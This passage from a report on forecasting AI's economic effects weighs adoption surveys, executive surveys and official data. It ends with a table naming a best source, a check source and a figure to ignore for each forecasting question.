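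No adoption survey is a good main source for forecasting economic effects. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that experts disagree about long-run effects mostly because they differ on what a given level of AI capability would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Surveys can narrow the part of that disagreement that concerns the speed of adoption, but they can't show whether new jobs will replace old ones or how much output a saved hour produces. Companies' expectations are not a safe substitute, and BEA advises forecasters to allow for how inconsistent those expectations have been.

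Official data measure changes in output and productivity but not their causes, so forecasters need experiments to estimate AI's share. Repeated surveys of executives can provide an earlier signal. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity. If that fell to seven in ten in a later round with the same questions, the change would be worth taking seriously, even if the size of the reported gains remained doubtful.

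The table gives a best source for each kind of forecast, a second source to check it against, and a figure to ignore.

| Forecasting question | Best source | Useful second source | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: how many US firms use AI? | BTOS, weighted by firm or by employment to suit the forecast | JPMorganChase's payment records, for small firms | McKinsey's 89% |
| Level: how many US workers use generative AI at work? | RPS | Gallup, which recruits its panel at random | Any adoption rate for firms |
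| Growth: how fast is use spreading? | BTOS, comparing each group with its own answers twelve weeks earlier | Ramp's index, downloaded as a whole series | McKinsey's chart from 2017 to 2026 |
| Depth: how much work do people do with AI? | The RPS series on work hours, from the FRED Blog | Gallup's rate of daily use | Any count of firms that use AI |
| Depth: are large companies scaling agents? | The yearly change reported by Tinkoff and colleagues | Epoch AI and Ipsos, on tasks people hand over to AI | The overall BTOS rate, which doesn't separate agents from other AI |
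| Economic effect: what is AI doing to output and jobs? | Official productivity and employment data, read alongside experiments | The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, once repeated | The 37% of McKinsey's respondents who credit AI with some profit |
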